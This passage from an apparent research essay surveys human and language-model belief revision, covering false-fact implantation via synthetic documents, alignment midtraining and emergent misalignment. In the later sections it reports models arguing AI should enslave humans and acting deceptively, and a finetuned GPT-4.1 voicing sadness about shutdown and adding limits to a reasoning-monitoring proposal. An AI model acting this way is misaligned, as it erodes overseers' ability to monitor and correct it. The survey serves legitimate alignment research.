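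The shift also affected memory. In the third experiment, students remembered their original ratings about half an hour later as closer to their final views than they had been. This is another reason to record values before the change.

### How much the starting views revealed

The students' verdicts would have been hard to predict from their first ratings alone. In the first experiment, the two groups' first ratings were 0.57 points apart on a scale 10 points long, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the second, they were almost equal.

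Only one of the ten opening questions in the first experiment clearly separated students who later decided for Quest from those who decided for Smith. The question was whether the law should regulate communications over the Internet. The average answer was 1.96 in the Quest group and −1.09 in the Smith group. The question separated the groups again in the third experiment, but not reliably in the second, which had only 19 students. Holyoak and Simon had not expected it to matter and found it by checking every question afterward. A forecaster with a complete record of the students' opinions would still have needed to know which one to use.

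After the experiments, Holyoak and Simon also simulated a student with a network similar to ECHO's, to show that such a network could produce the same kind of shift. They chose the links themselves. The simulated student began with weak opinions, including a slightly stronger one against regulating the Internet, and ended up firmly on Smith's side. Because the program updates its units partly at random, some runs of the same network produce the opposite verdict. So even a modeler who knew this student's network exactly could have given only a probability for each side.

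New information predicted verdicts better. In the third experiment, 32 students read that Smith had a history of honest criticism, and another 32 read that he had a history of harming and libeling companies. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Someone who knew only which version each student had read could have predicted 48 of the 64 verdicts, while always guessing Quest would have been right for 34. Any sensible theory would predict this effect. A more distinctive finding is that students who read about the dishonest Smith also became more likely to think that his message was unfounded and had caused the bankruptcy.

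The effect even reached a second case, about employees' bonuses, which shared one question with the first: whether an Internet company is more like a newspaper or a telephone company. In a statistical model, the effect was only 0.04 standard deviations at the far end of the chain, and the difference in verdicts on the second case could have been due to chance.

People's starting views were more informative in an experiment on a moral question. In *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024) asked 251 people to imagine leading a developing country and to approve or reject a coal mine. One adviser made seven claims for the mine, and another made seven against it. Some claims were factual, such as how many jobs the mine would create, and others were about values, such as whether the government should put the environment or human welfare first.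 People rated each of the 14 claims before and after the decision.

The verdicts were again nearly even, with 118 people for the mine and 132 against. The two groups began with fairly similar views and moved apart. But people's overall scores before and after correlated at 0.74, so those who started out more favorable to the mine generally ended up more favorable too. Predictions based on the first set of ratings would probably have been better than chance, although the study doesn't report how many verdicts they would have gotten right.

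A second study, with 600 students, tested what sets off the shift. It had four groups of 150:

- The first group repeated the original experiment, and their views moved apart to fit their verdicts.
- The second read the same dilemma but gave no verdict until after the second set of ratings. Their views moved apart as well.
- The third read about the country's coal, environment and poverty, but not as a choice between them. Their views changed slightly, but not in a direction that matched the verdicts they gave later.
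- The fourth read a history of pasta, and their views did not detectably change.

The second group's results suggest that people shift their views even when they haven't announced a verdict to defend, though they may have reached one privately. People do seem to need a trade-off for their views to shift. The third group's results contradict Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell's suggestion, in their 2016 review of coherence in moral reasoning, that any task requiring attention and understanding might be enough.

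If AI systems are similar, the cooking assistant might read that shrimp may feel pain and still not change its view of the recipe. The conflict would matter only when a question made it weigh the shrimp's pain against the cook's convenience. A forecast should therefore specify what the system will learn and what it will have to decide.

Runagall-McNaull and colleagues made their predictions from the general theory, without building a network for any individual. They found that people whose starting views fitted together poorly had more difficulty deciding. This could help a forecaster identify which values are likely to be unsettled, but not which direction they will shift.

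### When a principle gives way to a case

The forecasts for the cooking assistant mostly kept its general principle (causing needless pain is wrong) and dropped its verdict on one case (boiling shrimp alive is acceptable). People sometimes do the reverse. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used a dilemma in which a doctor could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone rejects killing the patient, although most people agree with the principle that one should do whatever it takes to save the most lives.

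In the first experiment, 195 people judged either this dilemma or a control story, then rated their agreement with the principle. Those who judged the dilemma agreed with the principle less. When 67 people returned about six hours later, the gap was still there (0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 later). The second experiment began with 373 people, and its analysis covered the 117 who returned. Among those who first rated the principle after the six-hour delay, a randomly chosen person from the control group agreed with it more than a randomly chosen person from the dilemma group 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The change therefore doesn't depend on asking people about the principle right after the dilemma, when they might want to appear consistent.

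The researchers predicted the direction in advance, based on an earlier experiment with a different dilemma, not on a computational model. Nobody rated the principle before reading the dilemma, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing the two groups. About two-thirds of the participants dropped out, although their ratings had been similar to those of the people who returned.

It is also unclear whether the dilemma changed what people valued or only how they understood "whatever means necessary". Horne and colleagues concede that some people may not have thought of killing when they first read the phrase. Ruthenis and Ngo would disagree about this case in the same way they disagree about lost concepts.

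The direction of change was easier to predict here than in the libel case because one belief was much stronger than the other. Almost everyone rejects killing the patient, so the principle was more likely to weaken than that verdict. Similarly, the cooking assistant's V1 could weaken if the assistant held its verdict on shrimp as firmly as people hold this one. People's agreement with the principle fell but didn't disappear, which basic AGM can't represent because it treats every belief as either accepted or not.

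### Which statement people give up

Psychologists have also tested AGM's assumptions. Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier (1997) gave people a rule, a fact and a conclusion that followed from them, and then contradicted the conclusion. For example, someone might believe that the lamp is lit if the switch is on, and that the switch is on, but then learn that the lamp is dark. Giving up either the rule or the fact would restore consistency, and AGM allows either choice.

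People gave up the rule more readily than the fact, and this preference was stronger when the problem used a realistic story than when it used symbols. This counts against Gärdenfors's suggestion that people usually keep general laws and give up single facts. In two further experiments with more complicated problems, people's revisions did not fit any of four formal definitions of minimal change.

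The AGM forecast for the cooking assistant protected rules from removal, including R2 (if shrimp may feel pain and causing needless pain is wrong, then boiling shrimp alive is wrong). Elio and Pelletier's results suggest that a person might give up a rule like R2 first. That person could then accept that shrimp may feel pain and keep both of their values.

People also often invent explanations, which a simple list of beliefs doesn't allow for. Philip Johnson-Laird, Vittorio Girotto and Paolo Legrenzi (2004) studied cases such as a gun that doesn't fire when someone pulls the trigger. People readily suppose that somebody had unloaded it. They even rated "someone unloaded the gun and there were no bullets in it" as more probable than either half of that statement, though the laws of probability rule this out. Revising a belief base only removes old sentences and adds the new one, so it wouldn't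 produce the explanation that someone unloaded the gun. Similarly, an assistant that learns that shrimp may feel pain might decide that boiling kills them too quickly to hurt.

The experiments suggest that people break at least two of the six basic postulates:

- Success requires people to accept new information. Horne and colleagues point to research on the death penalty in which people rejected or distorted evidence against their views.
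- Vacuity requires people to keep all their old beliefs if the new information contradicts none of them. Nothing in the facts of the libel case contradicted the view that the Internet is like a telephone system, but students who decided for Quest came to reject that view. (This assumes that mild agreement counts as belief.)

*Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (Baker, Denny, Freund and Meyer, 2020) tested people's reasoning more broadly, against the six postulates and the two further ones about conjunctions. People's answers agreed with only three of the eight in both everyday and abstract versions. Logicians intended the postulates as standards for rational revision, so these results don't refute AGM. But a forecaster can't assume that a system trained on human writing will follow the postulates.

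### What carries over to AI systems

The people in these experiments had emotions, limited memories and reasons to care what the researchers thought of them. All three could have affected the results, and none works the same way in a language model.

Emotion probably contributes to people's horror at killing a patient for organs. A language model might also judge the killing wrong because it was trained on many discussions of the dilemma, and might lower its rating of the principle because people in those discussions do. Its answers would then match a coherence model's predictions even if no process inside it made its beliefs fit together. Researchers could reduce this problem by using invented subjects, such as ziptons, that appear rarely or never in the training data.

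Memory makes a bigger difference, because a person who changes their mind in the morning may still hold the new view in the afternoon, while an ordinary language model starts each conversation with the same weights. A change of mind in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless developers train the model on it or the system saves notes. The six-hour result is therefore weak evidence about whether a value change in an AI system will last. A model can also process a long text all at once, so the limits on attention that make WanderECHO a better match for people may not apply, and standard ECHO could suit a model better.

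Social motives are harder to separate out. Horne and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment among unrelated stories and questions so that people wouldn't adjust their answers to seem consistent. Experiments on language models may need similar precautions, since some models have given up well-established facts under social pressure alone.

The experimental methods carry over to AI systems more safely than the results do. Researchers can ask a system about each value separately, present a new concept with and without a trade-off, and then ask again. With students, an even split on the libel case might be due to chance or to differences between the students that nobody had measured, and researchers can't tell which because each student can read the case for the first time only once. Giving the case to many identical copies of a model, as in the test suggested earlier for the concept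 "sentient animal", would separate these explanations.

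## How language models revise their beliefs

A language model can revise a belief within a conversation or through further training, and both processes differ somewhat from what AGM and the coherence models describe. Within a conversation, many models give up a conclusion when they lose one reason for it, even if another good reason remains. Training can implant most of the false facts that researchers have tried, but it works less well for those that contradict basic knowledge.

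### Losing one of two reasons

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests what models do when they lose support for an answer. In the simplest task, a model chooses among three candidates. It should pick whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the question. B is still correct because it has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the answer should change to A after the withdrawal.

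They gave this task to ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all the first answers were correct. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, the second figure rose to 74.5%.

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the models track where people are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, they decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

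| Dataset | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with explanation | Answer should change | Answer should change, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The low scores on the logic datasets partly reflect earlier mistakes, since the researchers scored the second answer whether or not the first was right. But on FOLIO, accuracy fell by half when the conclusion still followed from the remaining premises. In one example, the premises are that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna doesn't affect whether Milo is an animal. The high FOLIO score when the answer should change may not reflect good reasoning, because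 the right answer in those cases was always "unknown", and a model that gave that answer after every withdrawal would get them all right.

In AGM terms, the withdrawal is a contraction. Almeida and Casals list minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary, among the conditions on contraction. If the model's beliefs form a base, it has to remove only "B has priority". The scores and the selection rule remain and still imply that B is the right choice, so a model that abandons B has given up too much. A coherence network would probably keep B too, because B's score still supports it.

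The cooking assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it accepts that shrimp may feel pain based on two studies, one showing that they guard their wounds and another showing that they give up food to avoid injury. If a user withdraws the first study, the second still supports the conclusion. An assistant that responded like many of these models might drop the conclusion anyway and go back to its old recipe.

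Some of the models' written explanations suggest what goes wrong. In one case, candidate S had priority and the highest score, 837. After the researchers withdrew S's priority, two Gemma models chose X for having "the highest score at 774", apparently treating S as no longer a candidate. In a logic problem, Qwen3-32B wrote that a statement could no longer be derived, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". This confuses losing a reason to believe something with having a reason to disbelieve it, which AGM distinguishes as contraction and revision.

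The models varied widely around the averages. On the candidate task, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer 97.8% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, and OLMo-3-7B only 0.2%. But without written explanations, even Qwen3-32B was right in only 40.8% of the FOLIO cases and 28.2% of the ProofWriter cases in which the answer should stay the same.

Repeating a question right after a withdrawal might suggest to a model that the answer has changed. Park and colleagues tested whether clearer requests would help by giving five of the models extra instructions. When the answer should stay the same, telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. Telling them to judge independently, which in one version included a warning not to change an answer just because of a withdrawal, raised it by 1.8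 points.

Finetuning worked much better, but mostly on the task the models had trained on. On that task, it raised average accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset, in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training only on the candidate task raised average accuracy in those cases by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. The models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general way to reconsider evidence.

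Models can also revise too little. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 20 or 30 logic problems each. When a change to the premises should have overturned an answer that Qwen3-4B had gotten right, the model kept the old answer 60% of the time. These samples are tiny, but in the larger study Qwen3-4B also revised too little on ProofWriter, where it was right 49.0% of the time when the answer should stay and 15.4% when it should change. On the candidate task it revised too much, and the figures were 29.2% and 100%. The same model can apparently err in either direction depending on the task, so a forecaster can't correct for the problem with a single adjustment.

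### Evidence from larger models

The models in the withdrawal study are small compared with the leading models of late 2026. Related experiments on larger models suggest that increasing size fixes some problems but not others.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, and measured how much new evidence it takes to change a belief. Someone who has seen 1 head in 2 coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both think heads is 50% likely, but the next few tosses should affect the first person much more. The researchers gave a model some old tosses with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted its final estimate p to the equation

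p = c + aπ + Sκ

The slopes a and S show how much the old and new tosses count, and c is a constant. The number of new tosses that the old belief is worth is

w = m × a / S

For example, if there are 16 new tosses, a is 0.6 and S is 0.2, the old belief is worth w = 16 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 48 tosses. For an ideal reasoner, w equals the number of old tosses.

A record of 64 tosses should count as 64 tosses of evidence in a model's belief. Depending on the model, it counted as 20 to 53 tosses when the model read every outcome, and as 9 to 151 when it read only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the conversation, the record counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either format.

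The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers simply told a model how likely heads was, new tosses didn't change its answer to one question. For another question with the same correct answer, the belief had as much weight as 54 tosses. A forecaster who measures entrenchment with one question might therefore misjudge it for another.

The order of the evidence can also affect a model's decision. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports experiments in which models decided whether to convict someone as evidence arrived in rounds. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, conviction rates fell sharply. Under Bayesian updating, the order shouldn't matter. Both large and small models departed from this standard, even when prompted to follow it.

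Newer models seem better at taking into account who is making a claim. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) studies accusations in the party game Werewolf. In a preliminary experiment with six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, an accusation from a player the models trusted made them more suspicious of the accused, while one from a player they distrusted made them less suspicious. The Success postulate rules this out in basic AGM. A coherence network can represent it if the network links an accuser's honesty to the truth of the accusation.

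### What should change when a model learns a fact

Even if a developer knows exactly which fact a model should learn through training, it may be unclear what else the model should then believe. Model editing means changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about some fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with treating model editing as rational belief revision.

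Several of these problems have no known right answer. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If it learns that the Moon is made of cheese, it is hard to say what it should believe about the rocks the Apollo missions brought back.

The right conclusion can also depend on background beliefs. Seeing a green apple is very slight evidence that all ravens are black, because it leaves one fewer object that could be a non-black raven. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unseen objects there are. Two reasoners who disagree about that number can rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

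A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by predicting what a model will conclude rather than what it should conclude, but others are harder to avoid. A language model may express the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating, so an edit might change the beliefs of one imagined author but not another. The model might also have no procedure for revising beliefs through training. Neither text prediction nor training on human ratings requires a model to work out the consequences of new information. A few training steps that teach it the name of Beyoncé's latest album might therefore change that answer but not related beliefs. AGM and the coherence models both assume that a procedure for revising related beliefs exists.

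Hase and colleagues tested this on a model with 83 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on generated sentences about a simplified world. In that world, some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects what they probably do for a living. The researchers then edited facts in the model and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian reasoner that had learned from the same sentences. The model gave the new answer every time they asked about the edited fact. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model got that question right only 1% of the time. For instance, after an edit changed the university where Grace Stone Coates had studied, the model still gave the same occupation for Coates.

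This is weak evidence about large models, because the test model was tiny and had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean even before the edits. However, the experiment shows that a model can learn a new fact without revising the beliefs that depend on it.

### Implanting false facts

A different kind of training spreads new beliefs much further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods:

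- Prompting: They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- Weight editing: They used a technique called AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a claim about it.
- Synthetic document finetuning: They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

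One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this belief, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both produced beliefs that affected all three kinds of task, though less reliably for the most implausible facts. Weight editing often implanted one consequence of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief.

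Only synthetic documents produced beliefs that held up well under challenge. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the implanted belief for four turns. Beliefs implanted by prompting often collapsed, while most beliefs from synthetic documents survived. In a separate test, giving the reasoning model Qwen3-32B more time to think didn't consistently weaken the implanted beliefs, and the model rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

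Slocum and colleagues then used probes to check whether the models represented the claims as true. After prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model that held 20 implanted falsehoods alongside true facts, could still detect the less plausible falsehoods. The table shows how the results for synthetic documents varied with plausibility.

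| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenge? | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
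| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Less reliably | Yes |

The probe's detections don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims in the synthetic documents. Those documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, and the probe may have picked up on traces of their style.

A model might also be playing along with the documents instead of believing them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this could still explain implanted beliefs, and that such beliefs may depend on context. Slocum and colleagues partly address this by showing that a model told to pretend a false fact was true stopped affirming the fact under scrutiny much more readily than a model trained on synthetic documents did.

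It is less clear how much of this revision the models do themselves. The generated documents came from a detailed story that already included supporting evidence and some consequences of the false fact. If documents about shrimp pain also discussed recipes, the cooking assistant could learn a verdict on boiling shrimp from them without inferring it. But the models probably did infer some consequences. For example, one model that had learned the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

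Training can also change more than necessary, whereas AGM assumes minimal change. Early versions of the method made models bring up the implanted fact in answers to barely related questions, so the researchers added ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each document. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones.

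Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the two kinds of revision. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to believe any new fact placed there. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model acted on the fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time, while the model trained on 10,000 facts did so 86% of the time. The trained model's internal activations showed little sign that it was treating the facts as false, but it gave them up under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact did.

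### Coherence, entrenchment or neither

Basic AGM cannot represent a model that resists obvious falsehoods, but non-prioritized revision could explain this resistance by how firmly the model holds the beliefs that a new fact contradicts. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this. Before training, they measured the probabilities that the model gave to answers consistent with the false fact and with the true one. Across the 24 facts, these probabilities predicted most measures of the training's success with an r² of nearly 0.6. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive. The researchers fitted their curve to the same 24 facts and did not predict results for new ones, so their result is close to a forecast of belief revision but not yet one.

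Resistance was also a matter of degree. Implanted beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in the obvious falsehoods kept increasing with more. This counts against screened revision, in which core beliefs never change. It fits a coherence network, where enough new support can outweigh a conflict with old beliefs. Making the documents more consistent with the invented story also strengthened the implanted beliefs, as a coherence model would predict. But almost any system that learns from examples would learn better from more and clearer ones.

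Other results fit neither approach. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. AGM doesn't allow such a contradiction, and a coherence network would normally settle on one law or the other. Training may sometimes add a belief that is active in certain contexts without removing the old one.

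The reliability of training documents also had surprisingly little effect on what language models came to believe. Slocum and colleagues labeled every document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. The label weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. In the Werewolf experiment, by contrast, language models discounted claims from players they distrusted. Both families of belief-revision model could represent the label as a reason to reject the claim, so neither explains why it had so little effect. Forecasters may need separate models for how an AI system revises its beliefs in conversation and in training.

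The link between prior probability and success can't show whether entrenchment or coherence explains the resistance. A model may find a claim improbable because it conflicts with many other beliefs, or just because the training text often stated the opposite. Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing pairs of false claims that a model considers equally improbable. One claim would contradict an isolated fact, such as the year a famous bridge opened, and the other would contradict a fact on which many others depend, such as how gravity weakens with distance. If only prior probability matters, both claims should take about the same number of documents to implant. If coherence also matters, the second claim should take more, and training the model to doubt some of the related facts first should make that claim easier to implant.

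## How training on new beliefs or one value changes a language model's other values

The cooking assistant's values change because it learns a new concept that applies to shrimp. No published experiment appears to have taught a language model a new concept and then measured its values. The closest experiments changed a model's beliefs or trained it on a single value, then measured its other values. Changing a belief is closer to what AGM and the coherence models describe. But the most systematic forecasts so far come from an experiment that trained values directly, and the best of them use a model's internal activations instead of statements.

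### Documents about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to change a value by changing a belief. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents written by another model. The documents claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents attributed this claim to respected institutions and described choices that protect animals as more efficient and innovative. By design, none of the documents said that anyone ought to care about animals.

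For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers in which an assistant responded compassionately about animals. They then tested both copies with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and unfamiliar species. A judge model checked, for example, whether each answer acknowledged evidence that an animal can suffer. They repeated the test after training both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

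| Ordinary training examples added | Score after animal documents | Score after animal questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, though they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the advantage had disappeared. The documents may still have had some effect, because both copies had learned from material that favored animals. The gap closed because the first copy's score fell and the second copy's rose, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh can't fully explain.

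A separate experiment compared training on the animal documents with training on documents about urban density. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate toward people, even though they never mentioned people, and this effect persisted after further training. Scores for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to harmful requests did not change significantly. A coherence model would predict this pattern if compassion for animals supports compassion for people but has little connection to the other three traits.

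However, the test measured compassion, not whether the model believed the claim about AI systems. The documents also described AI systems recommending humane choices, so the model could have imitated those systems without inferring anything from a belief. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants did work better than documents that only praised animal welfare. A model's beliefs about assistants may therefore affect its values more than its beliefs about animals do.

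### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on documents about AI systems that misbehave increased misaligned behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a larger test, which also changed a belief. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well and another on 230,000 about AI systems choosing badly, and gave a third copy no extra documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

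On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy that had read about good behavior scored highest and the copy that had read about bad behavior scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and both copies did as well as or better than the one that had read neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

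On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the one trained on documents about good behavior. A graph with a support link from "AI systems behave badly" to "behaving badly is acceptable for me" would predict the opposite. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that both kinds of document may draw a model's attention to alignment failures, which could help it learn good behavior later. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that a model will adopt the behavior described in its training documents, especially in situations unlike those in the documents.

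### A belief about itself

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers finetuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still identifying as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AI models deserve moral consideration. When the researchers invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. Its attitudes toward safety testers attacking it and toward having a physical body did not clearly change. It remained helpful and acted on its new preferences only when a prompt invited it to.

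A commenter on the post argues that these preferences follow from a common view about consciousness. If conscious beings deserve moral consideration, then a model that believes it is conscious will conclude that it deserves autonomy, privacy and a right to life. A statement graph can represent this kind of inference, and the result is some of the best evidence that such graphs could forecast value changes. But the commenter proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The model may also have been playing a role, since instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious produced much stronger effects.

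### When the same examples fit several values

If a robot has seen only red cubes, its experience doesn't determine whether its goal is about color or shape. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created a similar ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for those cheeses.

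Before this training, each copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences, in one case by affordability and in the other by American culture. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences shifted less.

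The researchers changed what the model believed about the reasons for a value, and this determined which broader value it adopted. The two copies resemble Abe and Bob, who held the same beliefs for different reasons. To predict the difference between the copies, a forecaster would have needed to know these reasons as well as the cheese preferences, but the prediction would then have been easy because the documents explicitly discussed the broader value.

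In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer from a person's choices when they aren't told the reasons. They showed a model 5 to 40 choices by an imaginary user who always chose the option that combined a particular value with a particular superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the model to predict whether this user would prefer an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

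Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to focus on the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

The benchmark measured what models infer about someone else's values from examples in a prompt. It didn't change any model's own concepts, beliefs or values, and training might work differently. The choices also fitted both explanations equally well, so following the superficial feature was not strictly a mistake. The result still matters to forecasters because, if trained models generalize in the same way, an assistant trained on many examples of kind, formal answers might come to value formality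 more than kindness.

### Training on one value

Other researchers have changed a value directly. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 15 values, one value at a time. For each value, they took existing pairs of responses to the same request, selected the pairs in which only one response expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that response. In the main tests, they also instructed the model to express the value. They then asked the model to write about 212 political topics, and used another model to list the values each response expressed.

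Models trained on one value often expressed related values too. Those trained on creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained on justice also expressed fairness. A forecaster could guess these effects from the meanings of the words. But training on creativity also reduced refusals of harmful requests, and did so more than training on deception or violence. A graph built from definitions would probably not link creativity to refusing harmful requests.

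Some values were also hard to instill. When Arora and colleagues tried to get models already trained as assistants to express deception, the models most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding. They attribute this to the models' earlier safety training. But the deception training set was one of the smallest, with 1,780 pairs compared with more than 66,000 for empathy, so the training may have been too weak.

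Good values can also generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behavior improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then unexpectedly misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the finetuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

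The researchers had trained a behavior rather than a belief or a concept, but the result looks like a change in many values at once. They called it unexpected in a later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments did not predict the result. That account is secondhand, so it is only weak evidence of what experts expected.

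The leading explanation is that training can shift a model's whole persona more easily than it can teach a narrow bad habit. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), strengthening a general trait such as malice reduces a model's training errors faster than learning when to write insecure code does. Experiments support this explanation. Adding activity that represents the bad persona to a model's activations makes the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment.

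The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so stopping early usually prevented misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. A forecaster therefore needs to know the length of the training as well as its content.

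Betley and colleagues also found that the misalignment did not appear when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching a class about security. A coherence model can explain this as a competition between two hypotheses: the assistant writes insecure code because it is malicious, or because a teacher asked for it. When the examples supply the second explanation, they give less support to the first, just as the earthquake made a burglary less likely in Pearl's example. Nobody appears to have used a coherence model to predict this result in advance.

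Betley and colleagues left open how to predict emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives a partial answer. Before the narrow training, the researchers recorded a model's activations as it read each test question, and these activations could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterward. This helps predict which questions will get misaligned answers, but a forecaster would also need to know whether a particular set of training examples will cause any misalignment.

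Models with the same overall misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found this in a comparison of eight open models across thirteen training sets. A useful forecast would therefore include which values will change.

### How to compute a persona vector

The explanation based on personas depends on finding traits inside a network. Researchers do this with persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

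1. Write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as cruelty, and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model generate many responses to each prompt.
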